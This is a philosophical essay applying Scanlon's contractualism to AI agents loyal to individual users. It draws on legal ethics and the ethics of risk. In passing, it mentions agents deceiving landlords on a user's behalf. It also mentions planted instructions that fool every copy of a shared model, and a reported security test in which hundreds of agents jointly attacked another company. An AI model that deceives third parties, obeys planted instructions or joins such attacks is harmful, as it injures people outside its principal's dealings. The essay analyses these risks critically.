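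An agent has no friendships or artistic projects to protect, so any reason for it to be partial must come from Dana. Such reasons include her wish to run her own affairs and her need to confide in the agent without fearing that it will use the information against her. People can also reasonably ignore many strangers' needs because noticing them all would take over their lives, but this doesn't justify partiality in an agent, which could check whether a rival applicant had reported an emergency without taking up Dana's evening. A duty that would be too demanding for her might therefore be reasonable for her agent, though she could still lose a flat because of it.

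Nagel points out that Scanlon's test can give different results for a person who favours himself and a disinterested third party. A man may be allowed to keep the resources that make his life agreeable, although an outsider would have to save a larger number of people from starvation instead. A company that makes agents seems more like the outsider, because it has no special tie to Dana. It can answer that it is selling her a tool and isn't deciding who gets the flat. That answer is reasonable if its agent represents one applicant, but much weaker if its agents represent all six, because its design choices could then largely determine who wins.

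### Does the test assume the unfairness it finds?

Suppose Ruth rejects unrestricted loyalty because it is unfair. A critic could reply that the test is redundant, since Ruth had to know what was unfair before she could use it. This objection applies to Scanlon's theory as a whole. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, says the theory aims at principles that take each affected person's interests "fairly into account", and a critic will ask where the standard of fairness comes from.

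Contractualists reply that "it is unfair" is a conclusion, so Ruth can't use it as her objection. She has to say what the rule does to her, for example that she can't see flats because she works during the day. No one can conclude that the rule is unfair or wrong until they have compared her objection with other people's objections to the alternatives. This reply works in many cases, but it doesn't fully work for the six viewing slots.

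If Mrs Pell chooses at random among those who view the flat, Dana is certain to get it when her agent holds every slot. Under the one-slot limit, her chance falls to one in six, while Ruth's rises from zero to one in six. Dana's loss is five times as large as Ruth's gain. If the strength of an objection depended only on the size of the change, Dana could reject the limit.

A contractualist would answer that Dana loses only an advantage that the first rule gave her, and that fast software is a poor reason to give her a home ahead of others. Scanlon's theory allows this answer because people can object to how a rule chooses winners as well as to what they lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a lawn that survives if nine-tenths of people keep off it. Someone could reject a rule that let only a privileged racial group walk on it, even if the alternative was that nobody did. Favouring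 people with fast agents is much less insulting, but it also needs a justification.

The critic is partly right, because calling speed a poor reason is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from comparing the chances. Nagel accepts that Scanlon's method involves "moral thinking all the way down" and thinks it is valuable because it identifies the right questions. Here the method shows exactly what Dana and Ruth disagree about, but somebody still has to decide who has the better reason.

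### Nagel's deadlock

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Nagel raises the more serious problem that there may be no principle everyone has to accept. On aid to the poor, he thinks any principle will either require too much of the affluent, from their point of view, or give too little weight to the basic needs of the destitute, from theirs. If what is reasonable depends partly on a person's own point of view, both sides can reasonably reject whatever the other proposes.

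Loyal agents could produce the same deadlock when the stakes are high. Two parents' agents might, for example, compete for the last place on a clinic's treatment programme when one child is somewhat sicker than the other. The parent of the less sick child could reasonably reject a rule that made her agent give up the place, and the other parent could reasonably reject a rule that let that agent keep competing.

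Strictly comparing objections would settle the matter in favour of the sicker child, but this assumes the parents must view both losses from the same neutral standpoint, which Nagel doubts. Elizabeth Ashford takes the comparison further, arguing that Scanlon's contractualist reasoning supports a duty to make even great sacrifices to prevent something very bad. On her view, the protections in bounded loyalty could require a principal to give up far more than a viewing.

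It may help to separate the agents from the body that makes the decision. Nagel's contrast suggests that a parent can be partial where a disinterested official can't. The clinic could allocate the place by medical need, while each parent's agent made sure that her child's records were complete and correctly understood. Neither parent would have to abandon her child, and neither could reasonably object to the clinic's impartiality. This doesn't work where there is no impartial official. Mrs Pell, for example, owns her flat and can generally let it to whomever she likes, within the law. Deadlock is less of a threat there, because losing one flat is usually a smaller burden than losing medical treatment.

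### Agents with interests of their own

The objections considered so far have all come from humans. Scanlon's theory covers what people owe to one another as beings who can assess reasons, and critics have long asked whether it leaves out animals. If AI agents could assess reasons in the relevant sense, they might be entitled to object too. If they could suffer but not assess reasons, they would raise much the same difficulty as animals do. If they can do neither, they are simply tools and have no objections to consider.

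Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to make them safe without mistreating them. Saad (2024), summarizing an earlier draft, lists brainwashing, exploitation and confinement among the wrongs that developers would have to show they had avoided. An agent whose makers trained it to put Dana first could plausibly complain of brainwashing and exploitation.

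This objection applies almost as much to impartial agents as to loyal ones, because makers would also have to train an impartial agent to have the motives they chose. It more clearly supports having no agents, or agents that can't have interests. It may also favour bounded over unrestricted loyalty, since an agent with a conscience would probably find it worse to have to deceive Ruth than to have to help Dana. All of this depends on AI agents having morally important interests, which is unproven.

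### Contractualism in AI research

The idea that a rule must be justifiable to everyone it affects is now part of debates about alignment, the problem of which goals and values AI systems should have. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning systems with standards that people could agree on despite their different values. It mentions Gauthier, Rawls and Scanlon as sources for what makes an agreement fair, but leaves open which of them to follow.

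Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Keeling develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They criticise two common approaches to alignment, which are to make AI follow human intentions and to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both offer too little guidance when an AI system deals with several parties, and give too little weight to the need to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. In a talk on the paper at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) said that this account also reveals neglected ways in which AI systems may become misaligned.

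Gabriel and Keeling's argument counts against unrestricted loyalty. An agent that did exactly what Dana wanted would meet the first target, yet nobody would have justified its conduct to Ruth or Mrs Pell. The argument doesn't require agents to be impartial, since a fair process could produce a rule that lets them favour their users. Scanlon asks which reasons people have for rejecting a principle, while Gabriel and Keeling focus on the process that produces it, partly because people in a diverse society disagree about values.

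Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to turn Scanlon's test into a procedure that a machine can run. In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell their partner. Each person rates how much the matter affects a value such as privacy or autonomy, and the procedure ignores ratings below 2. The smoker gives privacy a 3, which supports silence. The partner gives autonomy a 2, which supports disclosure, because people make better choices when they are well informed. The higher rating wins, so the assistant says nothing. The procedure never adds ratings together, so ten people with a 2 would still lose to one person with a 3.

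The procedure leaves out part of Scanlon's test. It tests a single act rather than comparing general principles, and it uses each person's own ratings, although Scanlon's generic reasons are supposed to be independent of individual tastes. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that their link between the ratings and reasonable rejection is only informal. They also warn that people could manipulate their ratings to win. This is a particular problem for loyal agents, because an agent supplying Dana's ratings would have strong reason to give her the highest number on the scale.

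## Can the adversary system in law justify an advocate for everyone?

Lawyers already show the kind of loyalty that AI agents might bring into everyday life, and they have long had to defend it to the people it harms. Their usual defence is that courts work well when each side has an advocate who fights only for that side. Anyone who favours unrestricted loyalty in AI agents needs a similar argument to justify to Ruth a rule that lets agents ignore her.

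Suppose a letting company sues a tenant, Ines, over two months' unpaid rent and asks the court to evict her. Her heating was broken for much of the winter, and local law allows a court to reduce the rent for that. Ines has no lawyer and doesn't know that the heating matters, so she never mentions it. The company's lawyer has seen the repair records but doesn't mention it either, and Ines loses her home.

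### The lawyer's defence

An adversary system, as Freedman (1998) defines it in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, presents conflicting views of the facts and the law to an impartial and fairly passive arbiter, who decides which side wins. The company's lawyer could use this idea to defend her silence in three steps:

1. Both sides have an advocate.
2. A contest between advocates before an impartial judge finds the truth, or protects people's rights, better than the alternatives.
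3. The contest needs partisan advocates, and people may do what a justified institution needs from them.

If all three are true, she may disregard Ines's interests as long as she keeps to the rules of the court.

The philosopher Arthur Applbaum calls this kind of argument a division of moral labour. Each lawyer considers only some of the reasons that matter, and the system as a whole is supposed to account for them all. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, finds the same argument in defences of competitive markets and electoral politics, so it could also apply to AI agents working outside the courts.

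In its strong form, the argument is that things go better when everyone is partisan than when everyone tries to consider everything. The weaker form is that if some people are partisan, it is best for everyone to be, though it might be better still if no one were. This weaker form fits the prisoner's dilemma that Dana and Omar faced over buying agents. It gives a good reason to find Ines a lawyer, but it doesn't show that the company's lawyer was right to keep quiet.

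### When one side has no advocate

Ines's position is typical. Caspi and Rafkin (2024) report in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* that 91 per cent of landlords and 5 per cent of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases in the Tennessee county that includes Memphis. The defence of the adversary system therefore fails at its first step in most of these cases, because only one side has a lawyer. A passive judge makes matters worse, because one who relies on the parties to raise the facts may never hear about the heating.

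Caspi and Rafkin offered free lawyers to 307 Memphis tenants chosen at random and compared them with 833 who got no offer. Having a lawyer reduced the rate of eviction judgments within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61 per cent. It also roughly halved the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay.

Much of this gain came from outside the courtroom. During the first part of the study, lawyers could help tenants claim money from an emergency fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, lawyers still delayed the quickest judgments, but their effect at 180 days fell to 8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results are preliminary and come from Memphis, where the law favours landlords. Ines has a good legal defence, so she might gain more from a lawyer than most tenants there did.

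Universal AI agents would do most to repair this part of the defence. An eviction lawyer in Memphis costs roughly $250 to $350 a case, and software could cost much less. An agent that asked Ines whether anything in the flat was broken would have found her best argument.

Her side would still be weaker in other ways. Fleming-Klink, McCabe and Rosen (2023) found that a small number of lawyers represent the vast majority of landlords in eviction court, where they learn how the institution works and form personal relationships with the people who work there. An agent that had handled thousands of tenants' cases might match their knowledge, but probably not their relationships. The company could also buy a better agent than Ines could, as the earlier evidence on unequal models suggests.

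### When there is no judge

Freedman defends the adversary system mainly as a protection for rights. He considers it essential to a free society centred on individual human rights, and he links it to the guarantee that nobody may lose life, liberty or property without due process of law. This is a good reason to give Ines an advocate, since a court is about to order her out of her home. It is a much weaker reason to let Dana's agent haggle without restraint, because nobody is using state power against Dana.

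The contest also depends on the judge. In *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), the legal scholar Daniel Markovits writes that partisan advocates work "in the shadow of the structural division of labor between lawyer and judge". When Dana's agent bargains with Mrs Pell, nobody does the judge's job. If the agent exaggerates how many other flats Dana is considering, Mrs Pell has to work out for herself whether to believe it.

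A defender of markets would reply that competition replaces the judge, because Mrs Pell can turn Dana down and choose someone else. Applbaum accepts that a defence can take this form, but he asks its supporters to specify the mechanism and show that the necessary conditions hold. He asks, for example, how misleading advertising is supposed to make markets efficient.

Competition does protect Mrs Pell if she has many applicants and can see that Dana's terms are poor. But it doesn't help Ruth if she can't get a viewing anywhere, or people who can't tell they got a bad deal, as some of Anthropic's volunteers apparently couldn't.

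Agents could bring some of these dealings before a judge. If Ines's agent could take a dispute over a deposit to a tribunal at almost no cost, her landlord would have to consider that when bargaining. But a high rent or a missed viewing usually breaks no law, so a judge would have nothing to decide. Most everyday bargaining would still take place between partisans, without a neutral judge.

### People who are not in the room

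The judge in Ines's case hears from her and the company, but not from people who will be looking for flats next year. If free lawyers make it slower and more expensive to evict tenants who don't pay, landlords may charge everyone higher rents. *The Welfare Effects of Eviction and Homelessness Policies* (Abramson, 2022) uses a model of the rental market matched to data on rents, evictions and homelessness. In the model, publicly funded lawyers for tenants raise rents so much that homelessness increases.

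A later version, *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (2024), also finds that stronger protections against eviction make housing less secure, mainly because the problems that make people miss rent tend to last. Rental assistance works better in the model because fewer people fall behind. This fits the Memphis finding that lawyers achieved most while there was a fund to pay arrears.

This result comes from a model, and nobody has observed it in a real city. The Memphis trial compared tenants within one housing market, so it couldn't show whether providing lawyers for everyone would raise rents across that market. Caspi and Rafkin mention the risk but leave it out of their calculations. If Abramson is right, though, a renter who became homeless because rents rose would have as strong an objection as Ines does.

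Giving everyone an agent doesn't solve this problem, because people can have an advocate in their own disputes and still have nobody to speak for them in a dispute between two others. Next year's renters might all have excellent agents, but those agents would have no part in Ines's hearing.

### Does a good system excuse a harmful act?

Even if Ines has an advocate as good as the company's, the judge is fair, and the case affects nobody else, the company's lawyer still has to show that a good system permits her to hide what she knows. The philosopher David Luban calls this defence the adversary system excuse, and he argues in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that it is usually too weak.

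Luban is not convinced that the adversary system finds the truth, protects legal rights or is good in itself. He would still keep the American system because it works about as well as the alternatives. By the same reasoning, West Germany should keep its own system, in which judges take a larger part in finding the facts. This practical justification can support a general practice of partisanship, but it is too weak to excuse an advocate who does someone a serious injustice. Luban makes an exception for criminal defence, where the accused faces the power of the state.

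Applbaum argues that an institution may be justified in allowing something that a person within it is not justified in doing. A legislature might reasonably let lawyers stay silent because a ban would be hard to enforce, but each lawyer who stays silent still makes a choice that harms someone. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries.

In the imaginary country of Badland, everyone deceives and exploits other people for their own gain. In Roland, people want the same things, but each person appoints a trustee to pursue their interests and acts as a trustee for somebody else. For example, Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono and believes she owes Arista the best price she can get. The people of Roland do one another the same harm as the people of Badland, yet are proud of their virtue because they act for others. Applbaum replies that a promise to wrong someone has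 no moral force.

A world of unrestricted loyal agents would be much like Roland, with software in the role of the trustees. Dana could say that her agent misled Mrs Pell, and the agent's maker could say that it was only serving Dana. Neither answer gives Mrs Pell a reason to accept what happened to her.

Markovits also rejects the excuse, for three reasons that Zipursky (2010) sets out in *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice*, a review of Markovits's book. Markovits thinks a system would produce more justice if lawyers could stop when they were about to subvert it. He finds the excuse implausible where the law is flawed or access to lawyers is unjust. He also denies that good results overall can justify violating a particular person's rights. The first reason favours bounded loyalty, since a rule could require agents to stop at the same point.

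### Defending loyalty without the contest

In "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, tried to justify the lawyer's loyalty by comparing a lawyer to a "special purpose friend". As Kennedy (2025) reports, he held that people may set aside some of their concern for others and give it to whomever they choose, as they do in friendship. On this view, the company's lawyer needn't show that her loyalty improves the court's decisions.

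Fried limits what a lawyer may do for a client. He distinguishes the harm the law does when a lawyer uses its rules from wrongs the lawyer commits personally, such as lying to someone or humiliating them. The company's lawyer could press for the eviction, but she couldn't falsely tell Ines there was no need to attend the hearing. An AI agent under the same limits would have a form of bounded loyalty.

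Half of Fried's argument doesn't apply to AI, since an agent, as far as anyone knows, has no concern of its own to give. The other half is that a client needs someone on her side to help her use her legal rights. That half applies whether the advocate is a person or software, and it gives Ines a stronger claim to an advocate than the company has.

Markovits offers a different defence, which draws on two waves of modern writing on legal ethics. Luban and Wendel's *Philosophical Legal Ethics* describes the first as dealing with conflicts between lawyers' duties and ordinary morality, and the second with lawyers' place in legal and political institutions. Markovits worries that lawyers can't keep their integrity while regularly lying and cheating, as he thinks their role requires. He answers that they can see their work as fidelity to a client whose story they help to tell. He also argues that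 people who have been able to put their case through such a lawyer have more reason to accept a decision that goes against them. Zipursky denies that lawyers must lie and cheat, but he agrees that this link to the legitimacy of courts is the best justification for partisanship.

The worry about integrity largely disappears with software, because software has no career to regret. It is unclear whether people would feel that software had told their story. In Memphis, 42 per cent of tenants preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, although their average income was only about $1,400 a month. When asked why they valued lawyers, 63 per cent mentioned less stress and 39 per cent the chance to fight the eviction in court. They seem to have wanted someone on their side as well as a better result. But Markovits's argument concerns disputes that a court decides, so it does little to justify Dana's agent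 to Mrs Pell, who never receives a ruling.

### Fair play between people who both use agents

Applbaum thinks the most promising defence of some harsh tactics comes from fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a shared scheme should carry their share of its burdens. The principle usually creates duties, but he uses it to justify a permission. If two companies hire lawyers who use harsh tactics, and both gain from a system that allows those tactics, neither can fairly object when the other's lawyer uses them.

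Fair play might justify a lot of hard bargaining between agents. If Omar uses an agent to get ahead of other applicants, he can hardly complain when Dana's agent gets ahead of him. But fair play does not justify mistreating Ruth, who uses no agent, or Ines, who had no advocate when the company sued her.

Even between users, the benefit has to be one that people accept willingly. If Omar bought his agent only because other applicants had theirs, and would prefer that nobody had one, he probably hasn't accepted the scheme.

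## Should a risk from loyal agents be judged before or after it does harm?

Even a scheme that everyone joins gladly can seriously harm a few people. An agent collecting a debt might confuse two men with the same name, and the wrong man could lose his savings and then his home. Nobody can know in advance who he will be. Contractualists disagree about whether his objection should be weighed by everything he lost or only by the tiny risk he ran beforehand.

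Suppose ten million people live under a rule that gives everyone a loyal agent. Each person gains 10 units from saved time and better deals, measured by how much these matter to that person. Each also faces a one-in-a-million risk of losing 1,000,000 units, which amounts to ruin, because somebody's agent goes badly wrong.

An ex ante complaint is based on a person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Each person's expected loss from the risk is a millionth of 1,000,000 units, or 1 unit, so everyone expects to gain 10 − 1 = 9 units. Ex ante, then, nobody has a complaint against the rule, and everyone would have a complaint of 9 against dropping it.

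An ex post complaint rests on what a person actually suffers. With ten million people and a one-in-a-million risk, about ten people will face ruin. If the accidents happen independently, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

Each of the ten ends up 999,990 units worse off than without agents. If people dropped the rule, nobody would lose more than 10 units. The ten therefore have a much stronger objection than anyone else. The rule now fails, even though everyone had reason to welcome it in advance.

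Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that judging a risk ex post means looking ahead to the outcome we should expect and asking what people in that outcome would say. We can do this before any accident happens. For example, we may expect accidents to harm about ten people without knowing who they will be.

### Scanlon's case for judging by results

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon took the ex post side. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) sets out one of Scanlon's reasons. Suppose a rule forced a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. Medicine would advance, nearly everyone would benefit, and each person's chance of being chosen would be tiny. Everyone would gain ex ante, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the experiments right.

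A rule for agents could have the same structure. It might let companies test unfinished agents on a few unwitting strangers each year, because the tests would improve everyone's agents. Few people would have much to fear from that rule beforehand, but the strangers could still object to it.

Almost every useful activity eventually harms somebody. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. If his death counts in full, it outweighs the inconvenience to anyone of living without cars, and contractualism has to forbid driving. Elizabeth Ashford (2003) objected to Scanlon's view on these grounds, since avoiding every remote risk to others would be extremely burdensome. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015, first published in 2012), Barbara Fried calls this result "moral gridlock", a term she borrows from John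 Broome.

Scanlon thought it permissible to build television towers, even though some workers will probably be seriously injured, as long as the builders take adequate precautions. But he also thought that if a technician called Jones is lying under live wires in severe pain, we must free him at once, even if that cuts off a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Fried doubts that precautions explain the difference, because the builders could also have avoided the injuries by not building. The question is then how much we should give up for safety.

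In the ten-million case, judging risk ex post makes it hard to stop adding safety checks. Suppose a check would halve the number of people ruined, but its delays would leave each user 2 units worse off. Ex post, the check is clearly justified, because five people escape ruin and nobody else loses more than 2 units. The same reasoning justifies the next check, and the one after that, until the agents save nobody any time.

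Endörfer defends a more permissive ex post view, and part of that defence matters here. The worked case assumed that nobody would lose more than 10 units without agents, which is probably false. The patient who can't dispute a hospital bill and the tenant who doesn't know her legal defence may also face ruin. Suppose 25 such people would lose everything without agents, compared with the ten who lose everything because of them. The worst loss is then about the same on both sides, and many contractualists allow the larger number to break a tie between comparable losses. Scanlon argues that otherwise the additional people would make no difference to the decision, as if their lives didn't count.

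Only some contractualists accept tie-breaking, but those who do should care less about whether agents ever ruin anyone than about whether agents ruin more people than they save. Nobody has estimated either number, and the Memphis trial of free lawyers is at best a rough guide to how many people agents would save.

### One child at a time

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) made the most influential case for judging beforehand. In its example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance that it fails and the child dies, so about a thousand children would die. If the choice is judged ex post, after the harm, a death outweighs any number of paralysed legs, so the government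 has to choose Vaccine 1.

Frick thinks this is a mistake and asks us to consider the children one by one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the argument with a girl called Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had.

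The argument persuaded Scanlon, who changed his position in 2013 and credited an earlier version of Frick's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now prefer an ex ante view or a mixture of the two. If we apply Frick's argument to loyal agents, the rule becomes ten million separate bets, each good for the person who takes it.

But if everyone faces the same bet, the rule that is best for each person is also the rule with the largest total. Nine units each for ten million people is 90 million units, the figure a utilitarian would use. Fried therefore says that the ex ante view "proves too little". People turn to contractualism to stop small benefits to the many from outweighing ruin for a few, but judging the risk beforehand lets those benefits outweigh it.

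A contractualist can reply that when people face different risks, a policy can be better in total and still worsen some people's prospects. Fried accepts this but regards such cases as exceptions, at least for bodily harm, because we usually can't tell in advance who is at greater risk. Loyal agents are one of these exceptions, because we know that some people use no agent and so get the risk without the benefit.

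### The mine in the field

Sophia Reibetanz (1998) gave the standard objection to judging beforehand. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. Only you can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of it, so each has an ex ante complaint of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, measured in cases of pneumonia. Your complaint against having to go out is 1, so judging beforehand permits you to leave the mine there.

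This is hard to accept, and the ten-million case has the same problem. Suppose one engineer could remove the fault that leads to ruin, but only by giving up a holiday worth 2 units to her. No one else's ex ante complaint is larger than 1. If the largest complaint decides, she can reasonably reject a principle that makes her cancel it, and about ten people lose everything.

Reibetanz concluded that if we know someone will suffer a harm, that person's complaint should have its full weight even if we don't know who it will be, because the person's identity is morally irrelevant. Frick replies with the case of a single patient, Clara, who has the same choice as the children and picks Vaccine 2 for herself. If it fails, she has no complaint, because it was a sensible bet. It would be odd if she gained one just because 999,999 other children made the same bet and the vaccine was bound to fail for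 someone.

Frick's reply works better for the vaccine than for the mine, because Clara bears the risk and also gets the benefit, while the labourers gain nothing when you stay in bed. Most users of loyal agents are like Clara. But the engineer's holiday is like your night in bed, since it benefits only one person while everyone else bears the risk.

Fried thinks the mine is a puzzle only because philosophers ask for agreement at an arbitrary moment, after one person has turned out to have the only detector. Suppose we asked all 101 people earlier, when any of them might have had it. Each would have a 1 in 101 chance of pneumonia if the rule required removing the detector, and a 1 in 101 chance of an injury ten times as bad if it didn't, so everyone would choose removal. But Scanlon wants to justify principles to people who know their own situation, and asking earlier takes that knowledge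 away, much as Rawls's veil does.

Rüger extends the point about names with a third vaccine, which protects 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for a thousand whom doctors have already identified from their genes. Frick's view forbids this vaccine. If a computer failure then destroys the list of names, the same thousand children will still die, but Frick's view permits the vaccine because each child's chance of survival, as far as anyone knows, is again 99.9 per cent.

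In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 boxes with thick glass, which will disfigure the people inside and reduce their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage loses 10/26, or about 0.38, on average when the villain shoots at the weak box, and about 0.48 when he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change what we ought to do.

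Some defenders of the ex ante view will accept this result, since every hostage would choose it for himself. For AI agents, the lost list is the more awkward case. A company may know that its agent misreads the records of about a thousand people, and an expensive test could identify them. Frick allows us to go ahead without such a test if it costs more than people can justifiably expect us to spend. This is sensible when the test really is expensive, but it gives the company a reason to overestimate the cost.

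Suikkanen proposes a compromise called "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism. People object from the standpoint of how things turn out, but they can object to the risks they had to live under as well as to the harm they suffered. Anyone who holds such a view must decide how much weight to give a risk that never led to harm, compared with a ruin that happened. The case of the ten users who lose everything depends mostly on that weighting.

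### The abstainer's uncompensated risk

Ruth uses no agent, so she gains none of the 10 units, but she runs the same one-in-a-million risk as everyone else because another person's agent could mistake her for a debtor. Her expected loss is 1 unit. If people gave up their agents to spare her the risk, each of them would lose 9 units, so her complaint fails if complaints are compared by size.

Judging ex post also misses what is special about Ruth's position. If she is unlucky, she loses 1,000,000 units, while an unlucky user loses 999,990. Their complaints are then almost identical, even though the risk was a good bet for the user and Ruth had nothing to gain from it.

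Contractualists have discussed a very similar person, an Amish farmer named Jeb, in an example that Rahul Kumar (2015) adapted from Ashford. Jeb rejects modern technology and will never fly, but he lives under a busy flight path and is hit by a piece of a passing plane. In Endörfer's version, ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from the flights, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury, the same numbers as in the agent case. Kumar would allow the flights if airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation.

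The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists should test a broader principle than one about flying. Jeb, who gains nothing from planes, still gains from living in a society where people may follow their own way of life even if it imposes small risks on others. His horse and cart probably impose some on his neighbours. Under the broader principle, the freedom he enjoys may balance the risks he accepts.

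This reply applies only partly to Ruth. Planes don't stop Jeb from farming as he always has, so he can use the freedom he gets in return. If agents take the viewing slots and companies stop answering people who write to them without an agent, Ruth can't use her freedom to live without one, and the package gives her much less than it gives Jeb.

So Ruth's complaint has to rest on how the rule treats her as well as on the 1 unit. Kumar separates objections to how a kind of conduct would burden a person from objections to the conduct itself, and Endörfer lists unfairness among the second kind. Ruth can object that the rule is unfair because other people put her in danger for their own convenience, without asking her or giving her anything in return.

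Ruth bears this risk for other people's benefit. It would be surprising if that turned her complaint of 1 into one larger than 9, because then Jeb could ground every plane, but it could decide closer contests. Suppose a check before any agent acts against a stranger would cut everyone's risk to a tenth but reduce each user's benefit by 2 units. Users' expected gain would fall from 9 to 7.9, so they have a complaint of 1.1 against the check. Ruth's expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.1, so she has a complaint of 0.9 against leaving it out. Users choosing only for themselves would skip the check, and their complaint is slightly larger than Ruth's. But because she bears the risk for their benefit, she seems to have the better objection. An abstainer can't reasonably veto everyone else's agents, but she can demand more care than their users would choose for themselves.

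### One fault in every agent

The calculation so far has treated each accident as separate, but agents may fail together because millions of them could run on the same model. If a planted instruction like those in Liu's tests fools one agent, it may fool every copy of that agent in the same hour.

A shared fault can leave each person's risk unchanged. The table shows three patterns for the ten million people. In each, everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, and the expected number of people ruined is ten.

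| How agents fail | Chance that anyone faces ruin | Number of people ruined if so | Each user's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 99.995% | About 10 | 9 |
| Through a fault that hits one person in a hundred | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 9 |
| Through a fault that hits everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9 |

An ex ante contractualist has to treat the three patterns alike, because every user has the same prospects in each. That seems wrong, because a one-in-a-million chance of ruining an entire population looks like a different kind of danger from ten scattered accidents.

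The ex post view may make matters worse. Endörfer counts a harm in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. (He also describes this as each of n people facing a risk of about 1 in n, but then the chance that anyone is harmed is only about 63 per cent, so the threshold is somewhat vague.) Separate accidents easily pass this threshold. The fault that hits everyone falls far short of it, so we may discount complaints against it. An ex post contractualist could therefore forbid agents that ruin ten people but permit agents that might ruin everyone.

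Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, formulated a principle of equal treatment for equal statistical loss. It says to treat two cases alike when they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the losses are spread across possible outcomes. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that ex post contractualists must reject this principle. Suppose we must either fire a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person in front of us or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The odds of a death are equal. Zameska thinks we must destroy the box, because we owe a justification to the person we can see and there may be nobody in the box to owe one to.

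That argument doesn't distinguish between the patterns in the table, because all ten million people exist. But Zameska describes ex post contractualism as counting a bad outcome in full however improbable it is, which removes the discount. The shared fault would then count as heavily as the separate accidents, but so would every other remote catastrophe, which would bring back gridlock.

Steuwer's own proposal is to discount complaints by the objective risk people face, not by what anyone knows about it. This seems more promising at first, because a finished model either has the fault or doesn't. If it does, "one in a million" may only reflect the maker's ignorance, and the users' real danger could be much greater. But the maker has to decide on the evidence available, and Rüger is reluctant to make a moral theory depend on whether objective probabilities exist.

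A better argument starts from how bad ruin is for one person. A man ruined by a single agent can turn to his family, his bank or a court. If the same fault has also ruined his family, frozen the bank and left the court with a million other cases, he is worse off than if he alone had been ruined. Suppose this raises his loss from 1,000,000 units to 2,000,000. His expected loss then doubles from 1 to 2, and each user would have reason to give up as much as 1 unit for agents that run on several independent models. This is an ordinary personal complaint, which doesn't depend on adding up losses across people. It would not defeat the rule, since shared ruin would have to be ten times as bad as ruin alone before the expected gain disappeared.

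The one-in-a-million figure is also much less reliable for a shared fault. People can count ten separate accidents a year, but a fault that has never caused harm leaves no record, so an estimate of its probability is mostly guesswork.

Some people will still feel that the number of victims matters in itself. Frick's view allows for this, because he thinks justifiability to each person is one of several things that make an act right.

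There is some evidence that agents can go wrong in large numbers. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a security test that July. The agents could message one another, so a fault in a shared model isn't the only possible explanation. They were also taking part in a test, not working for customers.

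### When the agent learns whom it will hurt

Frances Kamm (2007) compares two policies for a town's ambulances. Under the speeding policy, ambulances may break the speed limit whenever this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Under the no-braking policy, drivers also must not brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Kamm accepts the speeding policy and rejects the no-braking policy.

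Both policies trade one death for five. She separates them because speeding was a good risk for everyone to run in advance, including the person who later steps into the road. By the time the driver sees the pedestrian, the risk is no longer in her interest, and he would be killing her knowingly. James Lenman (2008) argues more generally that a policy that is unacceptable to somebody at some time is plausibly never acceptable. Taken strictly, this would rule out speeding as well, since the policy is hardly acceptable to a pedestrian in the last second before an ambulance hits her.

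Fried thinks Kamm's distinction reflects psychology more than morality. We are horrified by a death we can see coming but not by one we merely predict. No harm is ever quite certain, because a gun can misfire. Whether we call a harm certain also depends on how we group the acts. One driver on one journey is very unlikely to kill anyone, but a government that sets the speed limit for millions of journeys is sure to cause deaths, though the driving is the same. Fried also asks why only the pedestrian's later objection counts if she agreed to the policy when she was as likely as anyone to need an ambulance.

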